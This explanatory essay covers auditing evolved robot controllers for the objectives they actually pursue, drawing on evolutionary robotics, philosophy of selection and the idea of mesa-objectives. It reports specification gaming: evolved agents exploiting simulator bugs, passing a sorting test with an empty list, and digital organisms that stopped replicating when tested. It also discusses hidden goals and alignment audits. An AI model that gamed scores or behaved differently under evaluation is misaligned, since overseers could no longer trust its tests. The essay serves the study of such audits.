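# Auditing evolved agents for the objectives they actually pursue

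## What evolutionary search produces and what an audit asks

In evolutionary search, a computer generates a batch of candidate designs, scores each one on a task, and replaces the poor performers with randomly altered copies of the good ones. It repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. When the candidates are agents (robots or simulated creatures that sense their surroundings and act on them), the search produces a **controller**, the network or program that turns an agent's sensor readings into actions. Alan Turing suggested in the 1950s that intelligent machines would be too difficult for humans to design, and that mutation and selective reproduction might produce them instead. Experiments with autonomous robots followed in the early 1990s. Floreano and Keller (2010) recount this history in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*.

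In evolutionary search, the experimenter writes a rule for awarding points, and the search copies whatever earns them. Nobody writes an objective into the agent, so an auditor has to find out later what the finished agent is pursuing, if anything.

Suppose a robot drives around a walled arena where, in every trial, a lit lamp hangs directly above a piece of food. The robot has a light sensor on each side and a third sensor that detects food at close range, and it scores a point each time it touches food. After a few hundred generations, the robot heads straight for the food every time. It may be seeking food, or it may equally be seeking light and reaching the food only because the lamp is always above it.

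### One generation of the search

The search begins with genomes, which are strings of numbers or bits that a computer uses to build controllers. In the robot experiments of *Cognitive Offloading Does Not Prevent but Rather Promotes Cognitive Development*, eight bits encoded each parameter of a neural network, such as a connection weight between −5 and +5. The first twenty genomes were random.

Each genome yields one controller. *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* describes a robot similar to the invented one. Its seventeen sensory neurons, eight for proximity and nine for colour, feed nine hidden neurons, which feed two output neurons that set the wheel speeds. The genome holds the network's 182 connection weights and no other information about behaviour.

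The **fitness function** is the rule that scores candidates and so determines which ones the search copies. The robot with 182 weights scored one unit for each food item it drove over, after which a new item appeared at a random place. A robot can do well once by luck, so experimenters average its score over several trials, initially sixteen in the *Cognitive Offloading* experiments. The **scored situations** are those that candidates meet in these trials during selection, and a controller's behavior in any other situation does not affect its score.

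In the selection step that follows, the scheme Floreano and Keller describe uses the genomes of the fittest robots to produce the next generation. The *Cognitive Offloading* experiments used a gentler scheme, in which each parent produced one altered copy. The copy replaced the worst parent if it scored higher than that parent, and was otherwise discarded.

The copying is deliberately inexact. Mutation changes parts of the copy at random; in the same experiments each bit had a 2 per cent chance of mutating during the first thousand generations and 1 per cent after that. Crossover, which only some experimenters use, joins parts of two parents' genomes, and may combine a useful steering circuit from one with a useful speed setting from the other. The new genomes become new controllers, and the round starts again. This process can work quickly; Floreano and Keller report that populations of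 eighty robots evolved to drive round a maze without collisions in under a hundred generations.

In the first generation of the lamp arena, most robots would spin on the spot. One might happen to have a connection from its left light sensor to its right wheel, so that light on the left speeds up that wheel and the robot curves towards the lamp. It reaches the food by chance once or twice, more often than its rivals, and its descendants fill the next generation, though no step in the process checked whether it had food in view.

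### What kinds of controller evolve

Many evolved controllers are small neural networks, often recurrent, meaning that connections loop back so that activity at one moment influences the next. The search may adjust only the network's weights, or it may change the wiring too. Nisioti, Pedersen and colleagues (2025) compare methods of both sorts in *When Does Neuroevolution Outcompete Reinforcement Learning in Transfer Learning Tasks?* One method, NEAT, starts from minimal networks and lets mutations add neurons and connections. Another, HyperNEAT, evolves a network that generates the weights of a second network, which controls the agent. An auditor therefore won't find the controller's weights listed in a HyperNEAT genome.

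Other controllers consist of logic gates. *Markov Brains* (Hintze, Edlund and colleagues, 2017) describes the best-known family. A Markov Brain is a row of nodes holding sensor values, motor values and internal memory, together with gates that read some nodes and write to others at every time step. Its genome has up to 20,000 numbers. Certain pairs of numbers (42 followed by 213, for one type of gate) mark the start of a gate's description, and most of the rest of the genome codes for nothing. Mutation can change single numbers, and it can also delete or duplicate stretches of 256 to 512 numbers, which can add or remove whole gates.

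Evolutionary search can also produce programs. In *Self-Evolving Scientific Agent Designs Physically Reasoned White-Box Fluid Control* (2026), AI agents repeatedly revise the source code of a controller that moves two joints in a simulated fluid, and a fixed simulator scores every version. The agents give reasons for their changes, whereas a classical genetic algorithm makes random ones, but the score still depends on performance.

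Most neural networks in use come from gradient descent instead. That method computes, for every weight, how a small change would alter the error, and shifts all the weights a little in the direction that reduces it. Evolutionary search needs only a score, which is why it can also alter wiring, gates and lines of code, where there is no slope to compute. The contrast is smaller than it looks, though. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) proved in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* that the simplest evolution of a neural network amounts to gradient descent with noise. They considered a single network, added a random Gaussian number of variance σ² to each weight, and accepted the change with probability min(1, e^(−βΔU)). Here ΔU is the change in the loss U, the error that training should lower, and β sets how strictly the rule rejects a worse network. For small mutations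 each weight xᵢ then follows

dxᵢ/dt = −(βσ²/2) ∂U/∂xᵢ + noise,

which is gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2. The equivalence does not extend to schemes with interacting populations or changing wiring, and those are common in work on evolved agents.

Evolution, like gradient descent, now works on large models too. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) tuned every weight of language models with up to eight billion parameters. In each round, they made thirty copies of the model, added different random noise to each, scored the copies, and moved the original model by the average of the noise, weighted by score. Both methods make audits necessary because they shape a controller by how well its outputs score, without putting an objective inside it.

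### Intention, fitness function and pursued objective

People use the word "goal" for three things here. The experimenter's intention is the result they hoped for, in the example a robot that finds food. The fitness function is the written scoring rule, which gives one point per contact with food in this arena. The **pursued objective** is the outcome that the finished agent's behaviour tends to bring about by adjusting to circumstances, including in situations where nobody scored it. For example, the robot drives round a box placed in its path.

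A real experiment shows how much the three can differ. Floreano and Keller describe robots with a simulated battery that ran down in fifty time steps and recharged whenever the robot crossed a black patch, the "nest", in one corner. The experimenters wanted to study homing, but their fitness function rewarded fast wheels and distance from the walls, and had no term for the nest or the battery. After 200 generations, the best robots roamed widely and returned to the nest with about a tenth of their charge left. A light tower stood behind the nest, so a robot returning to the nest was also approaching the light. Robots with a full battery drove away from the tower, so light-seeking alone cannot explain their behavior, but "return to the nest when the battery is low" and "approach the light when the battery is low" fit the return trips equally well.

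Light in such a case may be a **proxy**, something that correlated with high fitness in the scored situations and that the agent pursues instead of fitness. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) treats this as a general hazard of searching over agents by their results. Even a criterion that captures exactly what the designer wants can yield agents that pursue a correlate of it. His evolved example, taken from Brian Christian's account of work by Ackley and Littman, is a population of simulated creatures that could hide from predators in trees. They evolved such a strong attraction to trees that, once past reproductive age, they starved rather than leave them.

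A **hidden goal** is an objective that guides the agent in some situations but did not show in the scored ones. The robot's attraction to light was a proxy but not a hidden goal, because it was visible in every trial and only its interpretation was in doubt. Suppose the network also contained a circuit that drove the robot into a corner whenever the arena was dark. Because the lamp was always lit in the trials, this circuit would never have activated or lowered the robot's score.

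*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) supplied the standard terms for the gap between scoring rule and agent. The **base objective** is the criterion by which a search selects among systems, which for an evolved agent is the fitness function. Sometimes the selected system is itself an optimiser, which the paper defines as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective explicitly represented within it. This internal objective is the **mesa-objective** ("mesa" is Greek for below, the opposite of "meta"). The outer search selects on output alone, so the mesa-objective can be anything that produced good output in the scored situations. In the paper's example, which resembles the lamp, an agent trained to reach doors that all happen to be red may come to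 seek red things.

Many evolved controllers have no mesa-objective at all. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle without optimising for it, Hubinger and colleagues point out, and plants run on heuristics that natural selection fixed in advance. A toy calculation of theirs suggests when to expect heuristics. Let the search have P bits of optimisation to spend, each bit halving the space of candidates, on a task with N variants that each need a different policy. Finding a controller that can itself do x bits of optimising on the spot costs f(x) bits, and the search spreads the remainder over the variants. Each variant then receives

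(P − f(x))/N + x

bits in total. When N is large, x dominates and an internal optimiser pays. When N is one, it pays only if it costs less to find than it contributes. The model rests on assumptions that its makers call questionable, but it fits the lamp arena, where two crossed connections from light sensors to wheels do the whole job. There is no place in those two connections where "food" or "light" stands written as a target.

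Objectives can also evolve as explicit rules. *Habitats* (2026) describes a system that varies executable reward rules and trains simulated bodies on each one. One rule produced a steady backward gallop. An auditor can read such a rule, but the trained body has the same relation to it as the robot has to its fitness function, so the auditor still has to find out what the body pursues.

If a controller stores no objective, the word "objective" has to describe a pattern in its behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) defines this precisely. A decision is goal-directed towards a utility function (a rule giving each outcome a number) to the extent that one can predict the decision well by assuming it optimises that function. For a wheeled robot, one would predict how a food-seeker and a light-seeker would each steer, then see which prediction better matches how its wheels move. This approach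 draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. As *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) summarises that view, whether something is a goal-directed agent has no observer-independent answer, and one can ask only how well that description models it.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no such measure is objective. If a mouse that may or may not want cheese is put in a maze without any, every route is equally good, so even aimless wandering is consistent with cheese-seeking. Goals can also be described more or less specifically, so the same mouse might be said to want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger. Looking inside the agent doesn't solve the problem, because someone must still decide which internal pattern counts as which goal. They are probably right that no investigation will find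 the one true description of what an agent is after, but an auditor can usually manage with less. If the lamp and the food are in different places, a robot seeking food will take a different path from one seeking light, and anyone can check which path it takes.

### What an audit would have to show

An **audit** is an investigation of which objective an agent pursues. It may use inspection (examining the agent's internal structure or activity), behavioural tests, or both. The term comes from research on language models. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) credits Marks and colleagues with the "alignment audit", a systematic investigation into whether a seemingly well-behaved model pursues hidden, misaligned objectives.

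The obvious test for the robot is to hang the lamp in one corner and put the food in another. Going to the lamp doesn't prove that the robot seeks light, because a food-seeker may use light as a cue. But a food-seeker that finds nothing under the lamp will leave and keep looking, while a light-seeker will stay even if there is food within range of its food sensor. The auditor should also allow for a robot that seeks neither. If the food had been in the same corner in every trial, a controller that drove a fixed distance and turned left would have scored just as well.

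A description of what the robot seeks must match the controller's internal structure. A food-seeker of the kind just described needs a path from the food sensor to the wheels that can override the path from the light sensors. If the food sensor connects to nothing, the controller cannot distinguish a lamp with food from a lamp without it, so "seeks food" is the wrong description no matter how much food the robot has eaten.

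Evidence on such points comes in five kinds, and Hintze and colleagues cover four of them for Markov Brains. Structure is the wiring, which they draw as a graph of which nodes influence which. Activity is what the parts do while the agent runs. Hintze and colleagues record the state of all the nodes at every update and map which state follows which. In one brain that listened to a periodic tone, hearing the tone moved the brain from state 0 to state 28,753, and its later responses depended on the state it had reached. A **lesion** is the deliberate removal or silencing of a part to see what changes. Experimenters can hold a silenced node at 0, at 1 or at a random value, and the damage depends on which they choose. For behaviour, Hintze and colleagues urge experimenters to watch their agents, but they consider such impressions anecdotal at best compared with counts of food collected or distance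 travelled.

The fifth kind is **lineage**, the recorded chain of ancestors from the first random candidate to the agent under study. A computer can store the complete chain as the search runs, which no biologist has for any animal. The fluid-control system in *Self-Evolving Scientific Agent Designs Physically Reasoned White-Box Fluid Control* keeps every controller it has evaluated, along with its score and the design records behind it. For the robot, a lineage might show that the connection from light sensor to wheel appeared in the twelfth generation and spread at once, and that the food sensor acquired a working connection only three hundred generations later, if it ever did.

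## How selected behaviour differs from designed behaviour

Suppose an engineer had designed the lamp robot. An auditor could ask for the specification, which might state that the robot must find food and may use light as a cue. The circuit diagram would label one part as the food detector and another as the steering unit. If a wire made no sense, the auditor could ask the engineer about it. The answers might be wrong, but they would give the auditor a first guess about what each part does and a standard for judging whether it is faulty.

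An evolved robot comes with a scoring rule and a record of its ancestors' scores. Nobody chose the connections in its controller for a reason, so the record doesn't explain them, and the auditor has to work out what each one contributed. Biologists face the same problem when they study hearts and frogs, and philosophers have argued for decades about whether it can be solved.

### Selection for and selection of

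The philosopher Elliott Sober drew the standard distinction in 1984 using a toy, which he describes again in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* (2010). The toy holds large red balls, medium yellow ones and small green ones. Inside it are several disks with holes, which are large in the top disk and smaller in each disk below. Shaking the toy leaves the red balls at the top, the yellow ones in the middle and the green ones at the bottom.

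Suppose a toy sorts balls by letting small ones fall through holes to the bottom. Every green ball is small and every small ball is green, so the green balls reach the bottom, but their colour doesn't affect whether they fall. A small red ball would also fall through, and a large green one would stay on top. If reaching the bottom counts as success, there is selection *of* green balls and selection *for* small size.

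Sober distinguishes selection of a trait from selection for it. In organisms, there is selection of a trait when the individuals that have it are on average fitter than those that lack it, and selection for it only if having it causes their greater reproductive success. Hearts that pump blood also make a thumping noise, so the two traits spread together. There was selection of both traits, but selection only for pumping, because only pumping kept animals alive.

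In the lamp arena, there was selection for the connection between light sensor and wheel because it brought robots to food, which earned points. If the connection also made robots drift left in the dark, the drift spread with it, and there was selection of the drift but not selection for it. This distinction doesn't settle whether the robots seek light or food.

### Fodor's argument

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in his 2008 article *Against Darwinism* that when two properties almost always occur together, there is no fact about which one selection favoured. His example is a frog that snaps at flies. Where the frog lives, nearly all the small black dots in the air are flies, so a frog that snaps at black dots eats as well as one that snaps at flies. The two would fare differently only where most of the dots were something else, such as BB pellets. The claim that frogs were selected for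 catching flies is therefore partly a claim about what would have happened in that other environment.

Fodor thinks only a mind or a law of nature could make a claim of that kind true. If Granny breeds zinnias for market, and the zinnias that fetch the best prices also have the most elaborate roots, she is selecting for price, because price is what she has in mind. Natural selection has no mind, so the claim would need a law stating that one trait beats another. Fodor doubts that such laws exist, because a trait's value depends so heavily on circumstances. Being green helps an animal hide against a green background, but the same camouflage may hide it from mates. Without a mind or a law, he concludes, nothing separates selection for catching flies from selection for catching black dots. In 2010, he and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini built the second half of their book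 *What Darwin Got Wrong* around this argument.

Sober replied first in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (2008). He points out that "selection for" is a causal notion, and that causes can be real whether or not anyone intends them. Fodor had discussed the toy and granted that its mechanism makes it sort by only one property. A mechanism is therefore a third candidate for what determines which property is selected for, and nature has mechanisms too.

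In his 2010 article, Sober also appeals to experiments. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini accept that a drinker can find out whether the whisky or the ice causes tipsiness by trying each without the other. When two genes always occur together, geneticists similarly disable one, then the other, then both, and see how the animals fare. Such experiments supply the missing facts about what would happen if one property occurred without the other. As for laws, Sober offers a model from the biologist R. A. Fisher. If mating is random and sons and daughters take equal resources to rear, a surplus of males produces selection for having daughters. The model is general and holds even for populations nobody has observed, because it includes the conditions that determine the outcome.

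Sober's argument is the more convincing one, and it is even stronger for evolutionary search than for frogs. The scoring code filters controllers as the disks with holes filter balls, and an auditor can read that code. The auditor can also move the lamp, rerun old controllers and see which ones still score, an experiment that nobody can perform on extinct frogs. The experimenter differs from Granny, who picks the flowers herself, because the experimenter's intentions have no further effect once the code is running.

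Part of Fodor's worry still holds. In the lamp arena, a light-seeker and a food-seeker would earn identical scores, so the search could not favour either. The one that took over may have been the one that mutation produced first. An auditor could therefore know exactly what the search selected for and still not know what the robot pursues.

### What the frog is after

Some philosophers accept that selection is causal and try to use it to explain what an animal's inner signals are about. When a small dark thing moves past a frog, a signal in the frog's visual system triggers a tongue strike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004, revised 2022) describes two rival accounts of what that signal means.

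Ruth Millikan's account focuses on the part of the frog that uses the signal. The prey-catching machinery spread because it fed the frog's ancestors, which it did only when the signal coincided with something edible. On this account, the signal therefore means "frog food here", and a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake.

Karen Neander argues that a signal's meaning depends on what the part that produces it responds to. A frog's visual system responds to things that are small, dark and moving. It cannot respond to nutritional value, and selection cannot have favoured a sensitivity that no ancestor had. On her account the signal means "something small, dark and moving", so a frog that snaps at a pellet has perceived it correctly, even though the pellet isn't food. The visual system can still make mistakes, for example when a frog with brain damage snaps at an experimenter's hand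 or its own leg.

Paul Pietroski challenged Millikan's account of what mental states represent with a story about imaginary creatures called kimu. The kimu were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them a brain state that red things trigger and that they enjoy. Every morning these kimu climb the nearest hill to see the red of the sunrise. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, so the climbers survive, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's account, the brain state means that there are fewer snorf about, and nothing in a kimu's head represents red. Pietroski replies that if someone planted a red flag among a crowd of snorf, the kimu would eagerly join them. Millikan accepts this, because she holds that what a state represents may differ from what triggers it.

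The dispute is still open, and *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* cites more than a dozen attempts to deal with the frog and similar cases. An auditor does not need to settle the question of meaning, because the two accounts draw on different facts, both useful. Millikan's facts explain why the mechanism exists, while Neander's let an auditor predict what the animal will do next, including with pellets and flags that its ancestors never met. An auditor looking for the objective an agent pursues should therefore start with what the agent's sensors can distinguish.

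### By-products and executed adaptations

Some features of an evolved agent have no function. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin made this point about organisms in a 1979 paper, *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*. When a builder sets a dome on rounded arches, tapering triangular spaces called spandrels form where the arches meet. The spandrels are a by-product of the arches, but in St Mark's in Venice, mosaics fill them so well that a visitor might think the architect planned the building around them. Gould and Lewontin accused their fellow biologists of explaining too many traits as if each had evolved for a purpose.

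Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini borrowed the image to argue that natural selection cannot "tell the arches from the spandrels" (quoted in *What Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini got wrong*, 2011). But biologists know several ways a trait can spread without helping any organism, and Sober lists two. One gene may have two effects, only one of them useful, or two genes may lie so close together on a chromosome that the useful one carries its neighbour along. Both can happen in evolved controllers. A single connection weight affects a robot's movements in many situations, including some that never arose in the trials. When a mutation duplicates a few hundred numbers in a Markov Brain's genome, it may copy a useless gate along with a useful one.

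Even useful features can mislead an auditor who assumes that the agent cares about its score. The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides argued in the early 1990s that organisms execute adaptations and do not maximise fitness. An animal inherits mechanisms that raised its ancestors' fitness, and these keep running even if they no longer raise its own. The kimu would go on climbing hills if every snorf died out. In Carlsmith's example, the simulated creatures that loved trees starved in them. Applied to people, the claim is that human minds suit an ecology that has disappeared. Fodor objected, in an essay quoted in National Geographic's *Fodor's Non-Selection of Species*, that this diagnosis fails if minds were not selected for anything.

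Most evolved robots support the claim even more strongly than animals do. The lamp robot cannot pursue points, because it has no sensor for its score and nothing in its controller changes when it earns a point. Some evolved agents do contain an evaluation network, which scores outcomes, but selection shaped that network too, and the outcomes it scores highly may differ from those the fitness function rewards.

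### Scores that missed the intention

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories from researchers whose experiments surprised them. One of the oldest comes from Karl Sims's work, published in 1994, on simulated creatures made of connected blocks, whose bodies and neural networks evolved together. Sims wanted the creatures to walk or crawl, and scored each one by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Instead, they evolved to be tall and rigid and gained speed by falling over. Some added a somersault to travel further. Sims solved the problem by letting each creature settle before the scoring began.

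Peter Krcah later tried to breed creatures that jumped. He first scored the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached, and some of the winners were tall towers that stood still. He then measured how far the creature's lowest block rose off the ground. Some very tall creatures scored nearly ten times better than before, but they didn't jump. Each had a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole, and it kicked the foot of the pole upwards as it toppled head first.

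In Sober's terms, there was selection for tallness in Sims's experiment, because tallness caused the speed. Sims had planned for the creatures to walk, but they did not evolve to do so. It would also be a mistake to attribute to them a hidden goal of falling, since they fall mostly because of gravity and their shape.

Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted to evolve networks that learned during their lifetimes which objects were safe to eat. They changed the edible objects in every generation so that evolution could not fix the answer in advance. But they always alternated food and poison, so in the scored situations an item was food whenever the last one was poison. High-scoring networks evolved that had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensor input, including which object was in front of them. These networks reversed the last reward they had received, and so ate every second item.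 The researchers then shuffled the order so that the last item no longer reliably predicted whether the next was food.

This trick had not shown up in the scores, and "eats food, refuses poison" would have been an accurate description of the networks' behaviour in those trials. The wiring showed that the networks could not have learned to recognise food or poison, because they received no information about either.

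The same collection includes programs that passed a sorting test by returning an empty list, and digital organisms that stopped replicating when their experimenter tested them. Lehman and colleagues chose surprising stories from ninety submissions, so the collection cannot be used to estimate how often scoring rules go wrong. They believe from experience that the most common surprise in the field is that researchers select for something other than what they intended.

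### The robot that returned to its charger

Sims's creatures exploited a careless score. A fitness function can also produce complex, useful behaviour that it never mentions, as with the battery robot that Floreano and Keller describe. The original account of that experiment examines the robot's network in much more detail. Floreano and Mondada, in *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot*, reported in 1996 that they had run the whole search on a physical machine, a two-wheeled cylinder 55 millimetres across. In an earlier experiment they had rewarded it for driving fast, driving straight and keeping clear of walls. This time they dropped the term for driving straight, which left

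Φ = V(1 − i).

Here V is the average speed of the wheels and i is the reading of the most active proximity sensor, which rises near a wall. Both run from 0 to 1. The computer added up Φ over the robot's life and divided the total by 150, the maximum number of steps.

The robot scored no points while it was on the charging patch, so its only incentive to recharge was the chance to score for longer. A robot that never recharged stopped after 50 steps and could collect at most a third of the points available to one that ran for 150. Floreano and Mondada note that a robot could also have scored reasonably well by spinning in the open, away from the walls.

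The network took input from twelve sensors: eight for proximity, two for ambient light, one for the brightness of the floor and one for the battery. These connected to five hidden neurons with feedback among them, which drove the two wheels. The search ran for ten days and 240 generations of a hundred robots each. The room was dark except for the light from the tower beside the patch.

They then fitted the best robot of the last generation with a helmet that tracked its position by laser, and recorded its neurons as it drove. In the clearest test, they placed it at four points equally far from the patch, first with a full battery and then with about six steps of charge left. The robot steered clear of the patch when its battery was full and drove straight there when it was low. Only the charge differed, so the battery reading must have controlled the choice.

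Floreano and Mondada also switched off the tower's lamp. The robot still drove across the arena and turned at the walls, though its paths curved more. When its battery ran low, it circled in the middle of the floor for its last eighteen steps. They think it was probably searching for the light. The robot evidently needed the lamp to find the charging patch. But they describe no test in which the lamp was moved away from the patch, so it remains unclear which of the two the robot was seeking.

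In the recordings, one hidden neuron's activity stayed low while the robot drove freely, apart from brief changes after turns. When the battery reached a critical level, the activity rose until the robot arrived at the patch. Two other neurons were active almost all the time except near walls, which suggests that they handled straight driving and avoidance. The neurons' roles were only loosely separated, since the robot could not even navigate properly when the experimenters cut all the feedback connections.

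Floreano and Mondada also measured the same neuron with the feedback signals held at their average values, setting the robot down at regularly spaced points and taking a single reading at each. The neuron's activity formed a contour map of the arena that changed with the robot's heading but hardly at all with its battery level. An auditor would have classed the neuron as a position sensor from the maps alone, but as a battery monitor from the driving records alone. The researchers tried to capture both roles at once by disconnecting the wheels and recording for a few seconds at each point, but all the neurons fell into cycles unrelated to position, heading or charge.

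They compare the neuron to the place cells in a rat's brain, which fire when the animal is in a particular spot, and conclude that the robot had built a representation of its world that reflected goals of its own. The contour maps are weak evidence for this conclusion, because in a room with a single lamp, the activity of any neuron that receives input from the light sensors will tend to vary with position and heading. The test with full and low batteries is better evidence of an objective, because the robot changed its destination when its battery level changed.

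Floreano and Mondada also write that the robot created sub-goals in order to maximise its fitness. Selection certainly favoured returning to the patch, since returning prolonged the robot's life and so raised its score. But the robot had no sensor for its score and could not have aimed at it. It also coped badly when circumstances changed. After homing had evolved, the experimenters put small obstacles in the arena and let the search continue. Even the best robots then reached the patch from only a few starting positions. In a follow-up study, *Evolutionary Re-Adaptation of Neurocontrollers in Changing Environments*, Floreano found that homing populations adapted very rapidly to other important changes. That flexibility came from further selection, which replaced the old controllers with new ones.

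The robot's habit of always turning right when it met a wall may be a spandrel. The formula treats left and right alike, and the arena was nearly square with the patch in a corner, so a mirror-image robot that always turned left should have scored about as well. Selection favoured turning away from walls, but the robot probably turned right only because some early ancestor happened to.

### Unplanned functions in designed systems

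Designed systems also acquire functions that nobody planned. Lehman and colleagues describe evolved creatures that exploited flaws in the physics simulators engineers had written for them. Sims's simulator calculated motion by a simple method whose errors could build up at high speed, and some swimming creatures gained propulsion from those errors by twitching small body parts. His collision code had a fault that threw a creature into the air if it knocked two of its own corners together in a certain way. During the development of NERO, a video game released in 2005, evolving robots found a wiggle that carried them straight up walls because of a little-known bug in the game engine. An auditor who relied on the specification of any of these programs would have missed its unplanned functions.

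Millikan and Neander share a theory that an evolved part's function is whatever its predecessors did that caused them to be copied. On this view, a part that no longer does this is malfunctioning, even though nobody designed it. Functions can also change under selection. For example, Lehman and colleagues mention the theory that feathers first kept dinosaurs warm and only later helped birds fly.

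The difference is therefore one of degree, but it still affects how an auditor has to work. When Sims saw creatures shoot into the air, he could call it an error at once and look for the fault in the collision code, because he knew what that code was for. The homing robot's neuron came with no description of its purpose, and it took two kinds of measurement to find that it had two jobs. An auditor can work out what such a part should do from what earned its ancestors points, but only for the situations that were scored. An engineer who had built the robot could say whether its circling in the dark was a fault or a sensible way to look for the lamp. The history of selection can't settle this, because none of the robot's ancestors gained or lost points for what they did with the tower switched off.

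## Tracing signals through an evolved network

Floreano and Mondada examined their homing robot's neurons one at a time. Four years earlier, in *Analysis of Evolved Sensory-Motor Controllers*, Cliff, Husbands and Harvey (1992) had attempted something more ambitious with two simulated robots at the University of Sussex. They followed signals all the way from the sensors to the wheels and tried to explain everything the robots did. They borrowed their methods from neuroethology, the study of how nervous systems produce animal behaviour.

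### Two robots in a round arena

The simulation copied a real machine, a cylinder with two driven wheels, four whiskers and a bumper at each end. Cliff and colleagues gave the simulated robot two eyes, each supplying a single brightness reading. The genome specified where the eyes pointed, how wide a view each had, and how the network was wired. The robot moved in an empty circular arena with black walls and a white floor and ceiling.

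The fitness function rewarded time spent near the centre:

E = Σₜ exp(−s|r(t)|²)

Here r(t) is the vector from the robot to the centre of the floor at time t. A time step at the centre adds 1 to the score, and time steps farther away add less. The scale factor s ensures that a robot near the wall scores nothing. The formula has no term for light or vision.

Each population held 60 genomes. Every robot took eight tests from random starting points, most of them near the wall. Its fitness was its lowest score, because an average or best score can be deceptively high. The search ran for 100 generations, which took about a day on a workstation of the time. In a typical batch of eight populations, three to five improved only moderately on random networks, while the others came close to the maximum score. Cliff and colleagues analysed the best robot from each of the two top populations and named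 their controllers C1 and C2.

The networks consist of units with activity between 0 and 1. All connections have the same strength, and excitatory signals add up. An inhibitory signal cuts the receiving unit's excitatory output to zero. Each unit adds random noise to its input.

### How controller C1 works

C1 has fifteen units, and it is hard to tell from its wiring diagram how it works. Cliff and colleagues began by deleting parts that could have no effect, such as unit 0, which has no outgoing connections. They suspected that many of these parts had served a purpose in earlier generations. They then recorded the activity of every unit during a run, along with the robot's speed, heading and light readings, and set aside the units that stayed largely inactive or dealt only with collisions, which left eleven.

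The noise still made the records hard to read, so they switched it off, which no biologist can do with an animal. The robot performed almost as well without it. Finally, they redrew the network, ignoring its original labels. Several units that had started as inputs for whiskers and bumpers were now passing on visual signals, including unit 2, which turned out to be central to the whole controller.

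C1's eyes point almost straight ahead, 6 degrees either side of the robot's centre line. They receive the most light when the robot stands against the wall and faces the centre, because the white floor and ceiling then fill most of the view. From the centre, the black walls take up more of the view, so the light reading drops.

A run without noise starts near the wall, in good light. The light activates unit 2 through unit 6, and unit 2 vetoes unit 12. Visual signals also reach unit 11, which puts the robot into a tight turn. The turn brings the wall into view, the light drops and unit 2 becomes inactive, so unit 12 briefly becomes active. Unit 12 excites units 13 and 14, which turn the robot the other way, away from the wall. The light then returns, unit 2 vetoes unit 12 again, and unit 14 stops. Unit 13 has a connection to itself that keeps it active, and together with unit 11 it steers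 the robot along a wide curve to the centre. The light drops there too, unit 2 becomes inactive, and units 11 to 14 together make the robot spin on the spot.

Unit 2 therefore switches the robot between approaching and spinning. If the robot spins out of the central zone, the light rises and the approach resumes. The spin also drifts slightly because unit 11 cuts out now and then. This drift helps because the light is nearly the same across a fairly large area around the centre, and a drifting robot is more likely to cross the exact middle. With the noise switched back on, unit 13 turns on and off at random and the robot may change between tight and wide turns several times on its way, but unit 2 still controls when it spins.

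### How controller C2 does nearly the same

C2 also drives its robot smoothly to the centre, but in reverse, and keeps it there in tight circles. The robot's eyes point 60 degrees to either side, and only the right eye has any effect. The left eye feeds unit 6, which can only veto other units, and unit 6's input never reached the level needed for a veto.

Cliff and colleagues simplified C2 in two further ways. A unit that only passes on one other unit's signal works like a connection with half the strength and twice the delay. Two parallel connections work like one of double strength. The genome could not specify connection strengths, but these arrangements had evolved and served the same purpose.

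In the simplified diagram, the behaviour depends on unit 1. When the right eye receives enough light, unit 1 vetoes unit 15 and the robot turns tightly. Away from the centre, turning reduces the light, so the veto ends and the robot drives straight. Its route to the centre is a straight line with short bursts of turning. In the central zone, turning barely changes the light, so the robot keeps turning.

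The two controllers thus use light in opposite ways. C1 spins when the light falls below a threshold, while C2 keeps circling as long as the light stays above a threshold. They evolved from random genomes under the same fitness function, and their observable behaviour is very similar. An auditor who has explained one evolved agent therefore can't assume the explanation holds for another, even one with the same task and score.

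### Brightness as a proxy for the centre

Both robots respond to a brightness level that marks the centre of this particular arena, and nothing in either network measures distance from the centre. Cliff and colleagues point out that this level depends on the angles of the eyes and on the ratio of the walls' height to the floor's diameter. The arena had the same dimensions in all the scored situations, so the brightness level always coincided with the centre, and the robots evolved to use it as a proxy.

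No record of the robots' behaviour in that arena, however long, could have revealed the proxy. A test with different walls could, but an auditor would have to think of changing them. Tracing the circuit suggests this test and lets the auditor predict its likely result. Lower walls would take up less of the view from the centre, so C1's light reading there should stay high. Unit 2 should then remain active, and the robot should drive through the centre without spinning. With higher walls, it should start to spin too early. Cliff and colleagues were already working on varying the arena during selection, so that robots that relied on one ratio would no longer score well.

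Their method sets aside units that were inactive in the recorded runs. This is reasonable for explaining those runs, but it is a more serious weakness in an audit. They describe C2's unit 6 as redundant only for the behaviour they recorded. In a brighter arena, its input might reach the veto level, and the left eye would begin to affect the steering. A circuit for a hidden goal would look much like unit 6, with working connections but no activity in any record. An auditor should therefore work out what input would activate each silent unit before deleting it.

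### Networks as dynamical systems

C1 was unusual in having an identifiable switch. In almost all the networks they analysed, Cliff and colleagues found no clearly identifiable structure. An auditor can still study such a network as a dynamical system by listing the quantities that define its state and working out how they change over time. Randall Beer's *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (2003) applied this approach to one agent with fourteen neurons.

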